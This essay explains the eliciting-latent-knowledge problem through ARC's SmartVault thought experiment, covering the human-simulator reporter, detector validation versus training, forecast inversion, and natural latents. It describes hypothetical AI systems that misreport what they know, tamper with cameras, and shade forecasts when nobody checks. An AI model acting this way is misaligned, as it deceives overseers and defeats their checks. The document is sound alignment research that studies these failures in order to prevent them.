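# What a model's predictions reveal about knowledge it does not report

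## The problem: a model that predicts well and may report badly

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when the people asking cannot check the answer. The name and standard form of the problem come from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment. ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imagined model that forecasts camera footage so well that it must have worked out things the footage does not show. Here, a latent fact is a fact about the world that the human questioner cannot observe, such as whether a thief has really taken a diamond. An observable is something that somebody will measure and can score, such as a camera frame or a reading on a scale. Developers can train a model directly on observables, but they can train it on latent facts only as far as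 they can judge those facts themselves.

### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that guards a diamond. It has more sensors and actuators than its owner could operate well, so the owner has an AI system operate them and watches the room through a camera.

The system's core is a predictor. It takes the footage so far and a candidate plan (a sequence of actions for the vault's machinery), and forecasts the footage the camera will record if the vault carries out the plan. People watch forecast footage and judge how good the outcome looks, another model learns to predict their judgements, and a search procedure looks for a plan whose forecast footage looks good. The design is attractive because nobody has to understand the plan, and a plan that can stop a sophisticated burglar may be too intricate for a person to follow.

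It is also the weakness, because the camera shows a diamond on a pedestal whether the real diamond is still there, a convincing fake has replaced it, or someone has tampered with the camera. The search ranks plans by their footage alone, so it can't distinguish these cases. The owner could install more cameras, including some that watch the others. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but refuse to rely on it, because the owner would then be buying sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

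ARC would rather ask the system, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" To predict a normal-looking picture after a break-in, the predictor must somehow have taken the tampering into account, so it should contain that information. An honest "no" would be reason enough to reject the plan, even if the owner never learned how the theft worked. Whether good predictions amount to knowledge is a separate matter, for which ARC has informal criteria. Assuming they do, the difficulty is to build something that answers the question about the diamond using the information in the predictor.

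### Two ways to answer a question

To make the problem precise, ARC assumed that the predictor reasons by inference in a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram in which each node represents an uncertain quantity, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Each node has a probability for each of its possible values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. Together, these probabilities determine the probability of every combination of values the nodes can take. Inference means setting some nodes to their observed values and computing the probabilities of the rest.

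The predictor's net has nodes for the first part of the video, the plan and the second part of the video. Other nodes represent whatever else the forecast depends on, from the presence of the diamond to the voltage on a wire. The predictor sets the nodes for the first part of the video and the plan, infers the rest and reads its forecast off the nodes for the second part. The human who labels the training data has a net with different nodes, sees both parts of the video and the plan, infers the remaining nodes and answers a question from the relevant ones. ARC grants that no real neural network is this tidy but sees no reason why a tidy predictor would make honest answers harder to get, so failure in this case counts against a training method.

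The reporter is the part of the system that answers questions. ARC pictures it as a second output stage attached to the predictor. It shares all the computation the predictor uses to work out what is going on.

The *direct translator* converts the predictor's nodes into the human's nodes and answers from those. Suppose the human's net has a node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's net instead has a node for every point in space, and each node records what is at that point. The direct translator searches these nodes for the diamond and picks the human description that matches its position.

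The *human simulator* takes only the video, the plan and the forecast from the predictor, and feeds them into a copy of the human's net to compute what a person would conclude. If the forecast shows a diamond because of tampering that no person would notice, the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe, even when the predictor's own nodes represent it as being in the robber's pack. The two reporters differ in how they compute their answers, and the definition doesn't require the human simulator to have any motive to please. Researchers still use both terms in ARC's sense, for example in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026).

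Christiano had written the difference down as formulas in an earlier post, *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. Let the human's model of the world consist of possible histories s, a probability distribution P over them, and a function O that gives the observations each history would produce. The machine has its own histories s′, with P′ and O′. A human who reasons perfectly from observations ω gives to question q the answer

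HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

In words: find how probable each history is, given the observations, and read the answer off. What one wants from the machine is

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω))).

Here the inference happens in the machine's model, and the function c then translates the machine's histories into human ones. Christiano's example is a camera that shows a cat, either because there is a cat in the room or because someone has hacked the camera. The function c translates the first history as "cat" and the second as "hacked camera", while a translation that relies only on the observations gives "cat" for both.

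Only the second formula needs c, which could be very complicated if there is an ontology mismatch, meaning that the machine's concepts do not correspond in any simple way to the human's. ARC admits that it cannot precisely specify the translating functions, or even say why one should expect them to exist.

### Why easy questions do not settle it

The obvious plan is to train the reporter on questions that people can answer and hope that it stays honest on the rest. Christiano described this baseline in another post, *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. One model is trained both to do a job, such as making money, and to answer questions, with labels only for the questions that humans can answer reliably. If it buys a stock because it predicts a merger, it should mention the merger when asked. ARC's version for the SmartVault has a weak AI operate the machinery, so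 that any tampering is crude enough for the labellers to see. The hope is reasonable because the predictor has already inferred what is happening, and translating that may be the most natural way to answer.

On these training videos, however, both reporters are right, because the predictor has the facts and the developers chose videos from which a person could get them too. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its answers fall short of the labels. The two reporters give the same answers and so have the same loss, which means the labels don't favor the honest one. ARC could not say which of the two would be found by gradient descent, the standard training procedure.

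A labelling mistake can break the tie in favour of the human simulator. Suppose that in one video a thief swaps the diamond so neatly that the labeller marks it as safe. The direct translator is penalised for correctly answering that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator repeats the mistake and avoids the penalty. It gains this advantage only from mistakes that follow from how people read the evidence, since neither reporter could predict a random one. How many such mistakes training can withstand depends on how quickly the direct translator can be learned. ARC reckons that if 10,000 examples are enough to train it, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be tolerable.

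Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved formal versions of both points in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use the term "evaluation simulator" because the evaluator need not be a person. They call a model robustly capable if it does as well as possible, by the measure its training rewards, under every change in the distribution of its inputs. If the evaluator makes mistakes that a model can learn, every robustly capable model is the simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that does not favor any one of several equally capable models may still produce the simulator. They assume that human and machine divide the world into the same variables, so the tie arises even where translating between their concepts would be trivial.

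### The builder and the breaker

ARC typically argues from what may happen, using a game with two players. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker replies with a test case, which describes how the predictor and the human might each reason. The builder then describes the reporter that the strategy ought to produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it could produce instead. The builder may ask for details and try to show that the breaker's story is inconsistent. If the builder can't, the strategy fails and the builder needs a new one. The baseline strategy failed in the first round, where the bad reporter was the human simulator.

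The breaker's case must be possible but need not be likely. If a predictor could reason as the breaker describes, Christiano and colleagues write, "our training strategy is not allowed to fail". They set this standard because they fear that a method that works on today's systems could fail soon after systems outgrow human judgement, with little warning and little time to fix it. They also insist that anyone should be able to make a counterexample precise on demand, and they did so for this one using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. People in this toy world see only the number of living cells in each large block of the grid, and they think in terms of objects, which are patterns of cells. The predictor tracks the individual cells. To answer how likely an object is to be at a given place, the direct translator adds up the probabilities of all the cell histories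 in which the object's pattern appears there. The human simulator computes the counts that each history would produce and reports what a person would infer from them.

A strategy that loses this game may still work on most of the models anyone ever trains. The game doesn't measure this, because a counterexample includes no estimate of how often it would occur. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

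The breaker can count an answer as bad only if it is unambiguously wrong about a plain question of fact, a restriction that ARC calls the narrow version of ELK. A thief swapping the diamond for a fake is a fair test, but a thief replacing its carbon atoms one by one over many years is not, because people could argue about whether the old diamond is still there. Similarly, if someone replaced your chair at 7:05 with one chosen to look identical, a reporter would be wrong to answer that it is the same chair and looks the same because nothing has happened to it. ARC does not require the reporter to explain how the switch was done or to teach anyone new concepts. The restriction avoids disputes about meaning, and it makes each failure more significant because these are the easiest questions one could ask.

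### What the questioner can see, and when

After ARC failed to find training data that would reliably separate the two reporters, it turned to their inner workings, because many reporters achieve a low loss and some of them will misbehave on new inputs. A questioner with *internal access* can read or change the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) or measure how much computation it does. A questioner with *output-only access* sees only answers, forecasts and choices. A person who sees only what the reporter prints has output-only access, even though the reporter itself reads the predictor's activations.

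Outputs can serve as a training signal or as evidence, and the two uses are easy to confuse. For example, developers can build a test that compares a reporter's answers with the predictor's forecasts into the loss, so that training pushes the model towards passing. Or they can keep the test out of training and apply it once to the finished model, as an auditor would, so that the result serves as evidence.

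An Alignment Forum post, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, uses numbers to illustrate the difference between validating with a test and training against it. Suppose that one in ten of a developer's training methods yields an aligned model, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Suppose also that a slight change to a failing model would make it pass. If the developer keeps the test out of training, discards every model that fails and starts again with another method, then out of 100 models 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones will pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer trains against the test, a model that would have failed will probably just become one that passes, and the chance stays near 10%. The 50% follows from the assumed numbers, but the 10% also depends on a plausible judgement about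 how gradient descent behaves.

The advantage shrinks when the numbers are worse. If only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass, then passing even a held-back test raises the chance that a model is aligned to no more than 2%. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, adds that ordinary training objectives already correlate with alignment to some degree, so no test is completely independent of training. But it too holds that what developers leave out of training determines what they can still measure. The theorems of Friedl and colleagues apply to the first use, because they rule out a guarantee that feedback on behaviour will produce an honest model. They do not cover how much an auditor could learn from the behaviour of an existing model.

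For that auditor, the reporter's answers are poor evidence by themselves, because training rewarded them for agreeing with human labels. The answer "The diamond is safe" may show only what the labellers would have thought. Training scored the predictor's forecasts, by contrast, against what the camera later recorded, regardless of what anyone believed about the diamond. But the forecasts were not meant as reports, so the auditor still has to work out what they are evidence of.

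## The argument from a prediction to a belief

ARC argues that a good forecast is evidence of knowledge. Suppose a plan has the vault's machinery feed the camera a recording while a burglar leaves with the diamond. The footage then no longer depends on the room, so Christiano and colleagues conclude that a model that did not know about the tampering could not have forecast it accurately. The argument also applies beyond burglary. In another example from Christiano and colleagues, a video model may infer the positions and velocities of objects because it needs them to predict the next frame.

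One correct forecast isn't enough to show that the predictor has a belief about the burglary. A predictor that had missed the burglary would also forecast a diamond on its pedestal, and it would be right by luck. Accuracy across many plans needs an explanation other than luck. If the predictor forecasts an empty pedestal when the plan leaves the camera alone, and a diamond when the plan adds the recording, then its forecast depends on the recording. A questioner with output-only access can check this by deleting the recording from the plan and running the forecast again.

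The argument also depends on why the predictor makes its forecast. In the Bayes-net version, ARC claims that if the predictor forecasts a diamond *because* someone will tamper with the camera, the tampering must appear somewhere in its inferred probabilities. The forecast alone does not establish that the predictor made it for that reason.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that language models may track the truth in some domains even though they are trained only to predict a sequence. Evolution selected people for reproducing, not for believing truths, and people still track the truth in some domains. Some critics would reject any inference from a model's predictions to its beliefs, on the ground that a system trained this way doesn't really know anything. In Herrmann and Levinstein's view, this confuses what training aims at with how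 the trained system gets there. Their argument answers the general objection, but it doesn't show that any particular prediction rests on a belief.

### ARC's criteria for knowing

ARC has no formal definition of knowledge and does not expect one until somebody solves the problem. Instead, it judges counterexamples by seven informal criteria, which describe when a model clearly knew a better answer than the one its reporter gave. Christiano and colleagues don't present the criteria as necessary conditions, and they admit that they could not test them in an arbitrary situation. An auditor can still use them by asking what it would take to check each one.

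| Criterion | In the SmartVault | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The question is unambiguously about something in the outside world | Whether the diamond is on the pedestal | Reading the question |
| The two candidate answers are very different | "Safe" and "gone" | Comparing the answers |
| The fact has observable effects that people roughly understand | A theft leaves a bare pedestal and a lighter load | Knowledge of the vault and of people |
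| The model understands how people talk about the fact, and would answer correctly where people can judge it, if that lowered its loss | It can discuss imaginary thefts and what they would look like | Outputs, on language tasks and easy questions |
| The fact matters to the loss: different outputs would score well if the fact were different | A theft changes what the instruments will record | Knowledge of the task and its scoring |
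| Some feature of the model's computation is robustly correlated with the fact, and this correlation causes a lower loss | Activations that change when the diamond leaves | Internal access |
| On this particular input, the output scores much better than it would if the other answer were right, because of the same feature | The forecast fits a world with the theft better than one without it | Outputs and a counterfactual for the score, internal access for the feature |

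A model's outputs can show that its forecasts vary with the diamond's location across many cases, but not which feature of the computation is responsible, because two models could make identical forecasts in different ways. To show that a feature lowers the loss, someone would have to change it and see whether the loss rises. ARC's standard doesn't require a tidy internal "diamond" variable. Any feature counts if it correlates robustly with the diamond and that correlation lowers the model's loss.

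The comparison in the last row depends on which alternative world we choose. To test whether the model knows that someone tampered with the camera, we can suppose that the same burglar came but the camera kept working. The footage would then have shown an empty pedestal, and a forecast of a diamond would have scored badly. To test whether the model knows that the diamond is gone, we can suppose that the burglar failed but the recording played anyway. The footage would then have been the same, and so would the score. ARC asks only for "some kind of counterfactual", which leaves the choice open. But the forecast is clearly better evidence that the model knows about the recording than that it knows about the theft.

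### Turning a forecast into a probability

To learn about the theft itself, the questioner needs a downstream prediction, which is a forecast of an observable that the latent fact helps to cause. Suppose the diamond sits on a scale that reads either "loaded" or "empty", and somebody will check the reading. Given the plan and the footage so far, let q be the probability that the model gives to the reading "empty". Let a be the probability it gives to that reading if the diamond is gone, and b the probability if the diamond is present. The reading can come about in either of these two ways, so

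q = a · P(gone) + b · (1 − P(gone)).

Subtracting b from both sides and dividing by a − b gives

P(gone) = (q − b) / (a − b).

Suppose the scale nearly always registers a missing diamond, so a = 0.95, and rarely reads "empty" by mistake, so b = 0.02. If the model forecasts "empty" with probability q = 0.85, then P(gone) = 0.83/0.93, or about 0.89. The model may never have produced a statement about the diamond, and its reporter may output that the diamond is safe.

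The algebra holds for any model whose probabilities are coherent. To conclude that this model believes the diamond is gone, with a confidence of 0.89, the questioner needs four further premises:

1. The forecast is the best the model can make.
2. The reading is a *discriminating observable*, meaning one whose probability differs clearly according to whether the latent fact holds.
3. The questioner knows the values of a and b that the model itself uses.
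4. The model reached its forecast by way of the diamond's whereabouts, not through a shortcut that bypasses them.

### What it costs to hide a forecast

A model might understate the chance of an "empty" reading, just as its reporter might give a false answer about the diamond. With people, there is a standard remedy. Herrmann and Levinstein describe paying a forecaster by the Brier score, a rule under which someone who announces probability x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. A forecaster who really believes the event has probability p therefore expects

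p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)[1 − x²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (x − p)².

Only the last term depends on the announcement, and it is zero when x = p. Announcing a probability other than the one believed lowers the expected payoff by the square of the difference. Someone who believes the probability is 0.85 but announces 0.02 gives up, on average, about 69 cents of a possible dollar.

Herrmann and Levinstein point out that the remedy fails with language models, which cannot receive the money and might not care about it if they could. Their objection applies to an offer made in a prompt but not to training, which lowers the loss whether or not the model wants anything. In ARC's detailed version, developers train the predictor to maximize a lower bound on the logarithm of the probability it gives to the footage that actually followed. The logarithmic score, like the Brier score, is best in expectation for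 a forecaster that states its real probability. A predictor that regularly stated probabilities other than its real ones would therefore have a higher loss than necessary, and gradient descent would tend to correct this.

An answer in a conversation has no such protection. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word of existing documents, then adjust it using people's ratings of its responses. Herrmann and Levinstein describe the second stage as making models better at telling users what they want to hear. When such a model writes "there's a 5% chance that the scale reads empty", nobody may ever have compared statements like this with a scale. Even the first stage scored the model on predicting text, not scale readings. The figure may still match what the model believes, but training would not have penalized the model for giving a false one.

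Even scoring a predictor on observable outcomes does not fully prevent it from shading its forecasts. Training responds to average loss, so it only weakly discourages shading in rare cases. If concealed thefts make up one in 10,000 training cases, announcing 0.02 instead of 0.85 on each of them raises the average Brier penalty by about 0.00007. A model that could recognise when nobody was going to check the outcome could shade those forecasts without penalty. An auditor should therefore keep checking forecasts against outcomes after training, and should mix checked cases with unchecked ones so that the model has difficulty telling them apart.

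The formula also gives the penalty a model would incur by misleading someone who uses it. To move the inferred P(gone) by an amount d, the model must move q by d|a − b|, which adds d²(a − b)² to its expected Brier score. With the good scale, lowering the inferred probability from 0.89 to 0.10 adds about 0.54. If a and b differed by only 0.05, the same deception would add less than 0.002. A more discriminating observable therefore makes the forecast more informative and increases the penalty for falsifying it.

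Concealing a fact also hurts a model's performance when the model has to conceal it in other tasks as well as in its answers and forecasts. A dependent task is one that a model does better if it knows the latent fact, though the task never asks for it. Suppose the vault's AI knows the diamond has been stolen and has to decide where to send a guard. If it acts throughout as though the diamond were safe, the guard stays by an empty pedestal and the AI does its job badly. If it sends the guard after the burglar while reporting that all is well, it does its job but reveals that it knows about the theft. Researchers have since looked for this pattern in language models. A model whose developers reward honesty in some places and performance in others can take the second course without penalty, and probably has no reason to take the first.

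The model's best forecast may still be a poor one. A poor predictor's best forecast may give "empty" a probability of 0.85 even when the scale works and the diamond hasn't moved. That forecast is evidence of what the model believes, but the questioner would need to know the model's record of accuracy before drawing any conclusion about the diamond.

### When the observable carries no information

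If a convincing recording replaces the camera's feed, the screen shows a diamond whether or not one remains in the room. Then a = b, and the forecast q equals both of them for every value of P(gone). The formula becomes zero divided by zero, so even a perfectly honest forecast of the footage gives no information about the diamond.

The inferred P(gone) becomes unreliable well before a and b are equal. An error of size e in the forecast becomes an error of e/|a − b| in P(gone). With the good scale, where the difference is 0.93, a forecast error of 0.05 shifts P(gone) by only 0.054. If the difference is 0.15, the same error shifts it by 0.33. At a difference of 0.05 the shift is 1, the entire range from certainty that the diamond is there to certainty that it is gone. Small forecast errors are unavoidable, so a weakly discriminating observable is nearly as useless as one that doesn't discriminate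 at all.

This failure is most likely where it does the most harm. The vault's search ranks plans by their footage, so the plans that lose the diamond and still rank highly are those that leave the footage looking as it would if the diamond were safe. ARC lists ways that footage could show exactly what one would hope to see, a scene of apparently healthy, happy people, when something has gone badly wrong. The data may not come from the camera, or the camera may point at a moving picture. The people may be automata, actors trained to look happy, or the original people with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons.

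The questioner can respond by asking for forecasts of something else. ARC observes that each of these histories looks normal only because someone did additional work to make it so. That work may affect other things the questioner can measure, such as how much electricity the vault uses or whether a matching diamond turns up at an auction next month. The search for a plan must never use these extra forecasts, because it would then come to favour thefts that leave the vault's electricity use normal.

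The model may also have no hidden knowledge. Training rewards a predictor for using information that helps it forecast what the instruments record. If the theft makes no difference to any recording in the training data, a predictor that doesn't work out whether it happened will score just as well as one that does. When no observable distinguishes theft from no theft, the questioner therefore has neither evidence from the predictions nor the main reason to expect that the model knows.

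### Whose conditional probabilities?

Suppose now that the model has noticed something about the scale that the owner has missed, perhaps a vibration in the early footage. It has worked out that the scale is faulty and will probably read "empty" even with the diamond on it, so its b is 0.80. Its a is still 0.95 and its forecast is still 0.85. Then

P(gone) = (0.85 − 0.80) / (0.95 − 0.80) = 0.05 / 0.15,

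or about 0.33. The model thinks the diamond is probably safe. An owner who trusts the scale and puts b at 0.02 will infer from the same honest forecast that the model is 89% confident of a theft. The mistake comes entirely from the owner's ignorance of the scale, and nothing in the number 0.85 would reveal it. In fact, if all the owner knows is that a lies somewhere above 0.85 and b somewhere below it, then P(gone) could be anything between 0 and 1.

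Epidemiologists meet the same difficulty when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Their correction, the Rogan-Gladen estimator of 1978, is the formula above, where q is now the proportion of people who test positive, a is the chance that an infected person tests positive, and b is the chance that an uninfected person does. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to 225 pregnant participants in an East African survey, 12 of whom (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and had given one false positive among 32 uninfected people. With a = 0.941 and b = 0.031, the estimate falls to 2.4%. Its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mostly because b was measured on only 32 people.

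The survey could measure a and b because a better test could establish who was really infected. The vault's owner has no such test for the hard cases, but can use easy ones. The owner can give the predictor one plan in which someone lifts the diamond off the scale in full view, and another in which nobody touches it. These plans leave little doubt about where the diamond is, so the resulting forecasts of "empty" should be close to the model's a and b. This seems the most practical way to get the two numbers without access to the model's internals, and it would probably work with the faulty scale. The plan in which nobody touches the diamond would produce a forecast of about 0.80, provided the footage still showed the vibration.

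The step from the easy plan to the suspicious one may fail, because easy cases reveal less about more ingenious plans. Edwards and colleagues stress that estimates of a and b have to be transportable, meaning that they must still hold in the population to which they are applied. The value of a for a diamond removed in full view may not hold for one removed by a thief who knows about the scale. Suppose the thief would leave a counterweight 30% of the time, and the scale would then read "empty" with probability 0.02. The value of a would fall from 0.95 to 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 0.67.

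Impossible results offer a partial check on the assumed values of a and b. Edwards and colleagues note that some values are incompatible with what one has observed, and that the estimator then gives a result below 0 or above 1. If the owner assumes the counterweight figures and keeps b at 0.02, a forecast of 0.85 gives P(gone) = 1.27. No model with coherent probabilities could be using those numbers, so at least one of them is wrong. But the check catches only large errors. Both 0.02 and 0.80 pass it as values of b, and the choice between them determines whether the owner concludes that the model believes in the theft. Asking the model for its a and b would settle the matter if the owner could trust the answers, but whether to trust the model's reports was the original problem. Answers that conflict with one another can still expose some errors.

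### Belief or shortcut

Suppose that in the training data the scale read "empty" after 85% of the plans that cut power to the room, for reasons unrelated to theft. A predictor could learn this correlation and give "empty" a probability of 0.85 whenever a plan cuts the power. An owner who put that forecast into the formula with a = 0.95 and b = 0.02 would again get 0.89, even though the predictor made no inference about the diamond. ARC concedes that real predictors may use simple heuristics and correlations like this alongside anything resembling inference about the world.

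How serious this is depends partly on what counts as a belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers typically use "belief" to mean roughly taking something to be the case, which doesn't require active reflection. The questioner therefore doesn't need to find an explicit thought about the diamond. Ramsey's contribution to the symposium *Facts and Propositions* (Ramsey and Moore, 1927) allows that a chicken can believe a caterpillar is poisonous and show this belief by leaving such caterpillars alone. By this standard, a model that acts and forecasts as though the diamond were gone, across a wide enough range of situations, can fairly be said to believe that it is gone. The power-cut predictor fails this standard because its range is too narrow. It would forecast "empty" after a power cut even with the diamond in plain view, and it might miss a theft with the lights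 on.

A questioner can run those two cases. Each time the suspected shortcut and the theft would lead to different forecasts and the model gives the one that fits the theft, the shortcut becomes a worse explanation. This is the best reply available from outputs alone, and it is a good one against crude shortcuts. But it can't exclude a shortcut that nobody has thought of, and theorems are needed to establish what behaviour can determine in principle.

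Decision theorists in the tradition that Ramsey helped to found have proved that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, the person can be represented as having definite probabilities and desires. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, pointed out that the same preferences are also consistent with degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless one assumes the usual theory of expected utility. So a person who can be represented as having probabilities may not actually have them. The same caution applies to the scale's figure of 0.89, which is the probability that the model would have to give to the theft if it had coherent probabilities and used the assumed a and b. The formula will produce such a figure even for a model that has no opinion about diamonds.

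Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that researchers should look for a language model's beliefs in its internal workings. They argue that it isn't clear that these models have preferences, and that their behaviour gives an interpreter little evidence, since they produce text and neither plan far ahead nor act physically. The second reason has become somewhat weaker since 2024, as developers have set language models to work as agents that carry out long tasks, but the first still holds. However, researchers can read and alter every activation in a language model, which no one can do with a human brain.

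"Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" proposes four standards for calling an internal representation a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. The representation should be accurate on questions where the model ought to know the truth. It should be coherent, respecting negation and staying the same when a sentence is rephrased. It should be uniform, working the same way for cities as for numbers. Finally, the model should use it to determine its output in the way that a belief would.

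Their evidence on accuracy should also caution anyone who relies on outputs. Other researchers had trained probes, small models that read a language model's activations, to distinguish true statements from false ones. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as one denying that Paris is the capital of France, accuracy on common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had found something that coincided with truth on the original sentences but not on the new ones. Similarly, a model can forecast correctly on the cases tested without having the knowledge those forecasts suggest, and a new case may reveal this.

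Use is the standard closest to the fourth premise. To test it properly, researchers have to change the activations that seem to mark a statement as true so that they mark it as false, then check whether the model's performance worsens as expected. An outsider can only change what the model reads. If the forecast changes when the outsider tells the model that the diamond is gone, this shows that the model can use the information when given it, but the model may not have already worked it out in the case under investigation.

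Behaviour is also hard to interpret because it depends on aims as well as beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that having more true beliefs helps both an honest model and a deceptive one, though the two will say different things. When a predictor is scored on observables, the loss largely fixes its aim, so its forecasts can be read as evidence of what it believes about the world. A language model's aim in conversation is uncertain. An honest model that had missed the theft and a dishonest one that had noticed it would both say "The diamond is safe", and the difference would have to show in some task where deceiving the questioner does not benefit the model.

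## What outputs alone can prove about a model's beliefs

Suppose the vault's owner has two predictors, and each forecasts two observables: whether the scale will read "empty", and whether a matching diamond will turn up at an auction next month. The *diamond model* has a hidden variable for whether the diamond is gone, and gives this a probability of 0.5. If the diamond is gone, the scale reads "empty" with probability 0.9, and a matching diamond turns up at the auction with probability 0.5. If it is still there, the scale reads "empty" with probability 0.1, and no matching diamond turns up at the auction. The two observables are independent given whether the diamond is gone.

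The hidden variable in the *sensor model* is the reading the scale is about to show, and the model has no variable for the diamond. It assigns "empty" and "loaded" a probability of 0.5 each. The probability it assigns to a matching diamond at the auction is 0.45 after "empty" and 0.05 after "loaded".

| Scale | Matching diamond at auction | Diamond model | Sensor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Empty" | Yes | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225 | 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225 |
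| "Empty" | No | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.275 | 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275 |
| "Loaded" | Yes | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.025 | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 |
| "Loaded" | No | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.475 | 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 |

Models like these are *observationally equivalent*, meaning they give the same probability to every combination of observables. Every scoring rule therefore gives them the same score, however many readings the owner collects. If the owner put the sensor model's forecast into the inversion formula, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the result would be P(gone) = 0.5, which matches the diamond model's belief even though the sensor model has no such belief.

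Adding instruments doesn't remove the problem, because a sensor model can store the probability of every combination of readings for every plan, though this makes it very large. With 20 two-valued instruments that depend only on the diamond, the diamond model needs 41 numbers for each plan: one for the diamond and two for each instrument. A full table needs 1,048,575. If training tends to find compact models, it will probably find something closer to the diamond model. That expectation is reasonable, but it rests on an assumption about training, not on the outputs.

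### When two models must share a hidden variable

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which a person can be sure that another model's hidden variable contains the information in their own model's hidden variable, given that both models make the same forecasts.

A *natural latent* is a hidden variable that meets two conditions for a pair of observables. It *mediates* between them, meaning that they are independent once its value is known. It is also *redundant*, meaning that either observable alone is enough to determine it. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent, because any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to estimate it, and the detailed states of distant chunks are independent given the temperature.

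Suppose the owner and the predictor assign the same probability to every combination of values of two observables, and each has a hidden variable that mediates between the observables. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the owner's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the predictor's if and only if the owner's variable is a natural latent.

Any information that the two observables share must pass through the predictor's mediating variable. If the owner's variable is redundant, each observable carries its value, so the predictor's variable must carry it too. For the converse, the predictor may use either observable as its hidden variable, because an observable trivially mediates between itself and anything else. The sensor model uses the scale this way. To be recoverable whichever hidden variable the predictor uses, the owner's variable must therefore be recoverable from the scale alone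 and, by the same reasoning, from the auction alone.

The diamond's whereabouts fail this condition by a wide margin. The diamond is equally likely to be gone or still there, which is one bit of uncertainty. Knowing the scale reading leaves 0.47 bits on average, and knowing the auction result leaves 0.69. An approximate version of the theorem bounds the uncertainty that can remain given the predictor's variable. When the variables mediate exactly, the bound is twice the larger of these two figures, or 1.38 bits. This is more than the owner's initial uncertainty, so the theorem gives no guarantee here.

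Better instruments can change this. If each of the two observables is replaced with a bank of nine scales that are each right 90% of the time and err independently, a majority vote within a bank is wrong less than once in 1,000 times. Each bank then leaves at most about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about where the diamond is. Any predictor that makes the same forecasts and has a mediating variable must therefore encode the diamond's location with at most about 0.02 bits of uncertainty.

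The theorem establishes that information about the diamond's location is present, but not that the predictor has a separate variable for the diamond. A sensor model could satisfy the guarantee by using one bank's readings as its hidden variable, because those readings reveal where the diamond is. An owner who had the readings and could interpret them wouldn't need to ask the predictor, so the guarantee is more useful before anyone has taken the readings. It doesn't help against tampering that makes both banks read "loaded" regardless of the diamond, because the diamond's location is then no longer redundant across the banks.

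The theorems also require the owner and the predictor to agree about the observables, but a predictor worth questioning usually forecasts better than its owner. In the comments on the forum post *Natural Latents*, one reader suggested that people's concepts should still map onto a superintelligence's wherever it models the world only slightly better than they do. Someone replied that this is true if the theorems hold when the two only approximately agree about observables, but said that they don't always. A version based on Solomonoff induction, which favours hypotheses that a short program can express, does hold under approximate agreement.

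The conditions are probably most useful to a researcher with access to a model's internals. Suppose someone has rolled a biased die many times. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes looking for activations that mediate between two batches of rolls and can be estimated from either batch alone. Such activations must encode approximately what a person means by the die's bias. Someone who sees only outputs can't check whether a model's internal variable mediates between anything.

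### What choices reveal

Someone who can see only a system's outputs can study its choices as well as its forecasts. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that the choices of a sufficiently capable agent are enough to determine an accurate model of its environment.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, in which the agent always sees its current state and can reach any state from any other. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, and these transition probabilities never change. A "world model" here means a set of estimates of these probabilities. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "eventually reach this state" or "be in that state next", or a set of alternative sequences, any of which counts as success. Its depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The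 theorem requires that on every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. It assumes nothing about how developers built or trained the agent.

The proof works by offering the agent a series of choices. Suppose the vault's door jams with probability 0.3 whenever the machinery shuts it, and the questioner wants to recover this number. For each value of r, the questioner asks the agent to shut the door ten times and aim for either at most r jams or more than r jams. The agent's first action commits it to one of these goals. When r = 2, an optimal agent chooses "more than two", because the chance of at most two jams is only 0.38. When r = 3, it switches to "at most three", which has a chance of 0.65. The switch occurs at the median number of jams, and three jams in ten attempts suggests a probability of about 0.3.

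An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but a longer series of attempts makes this matter less. If p is the true transition probability and p̂ the estimate recovered from the agent's choices, then

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

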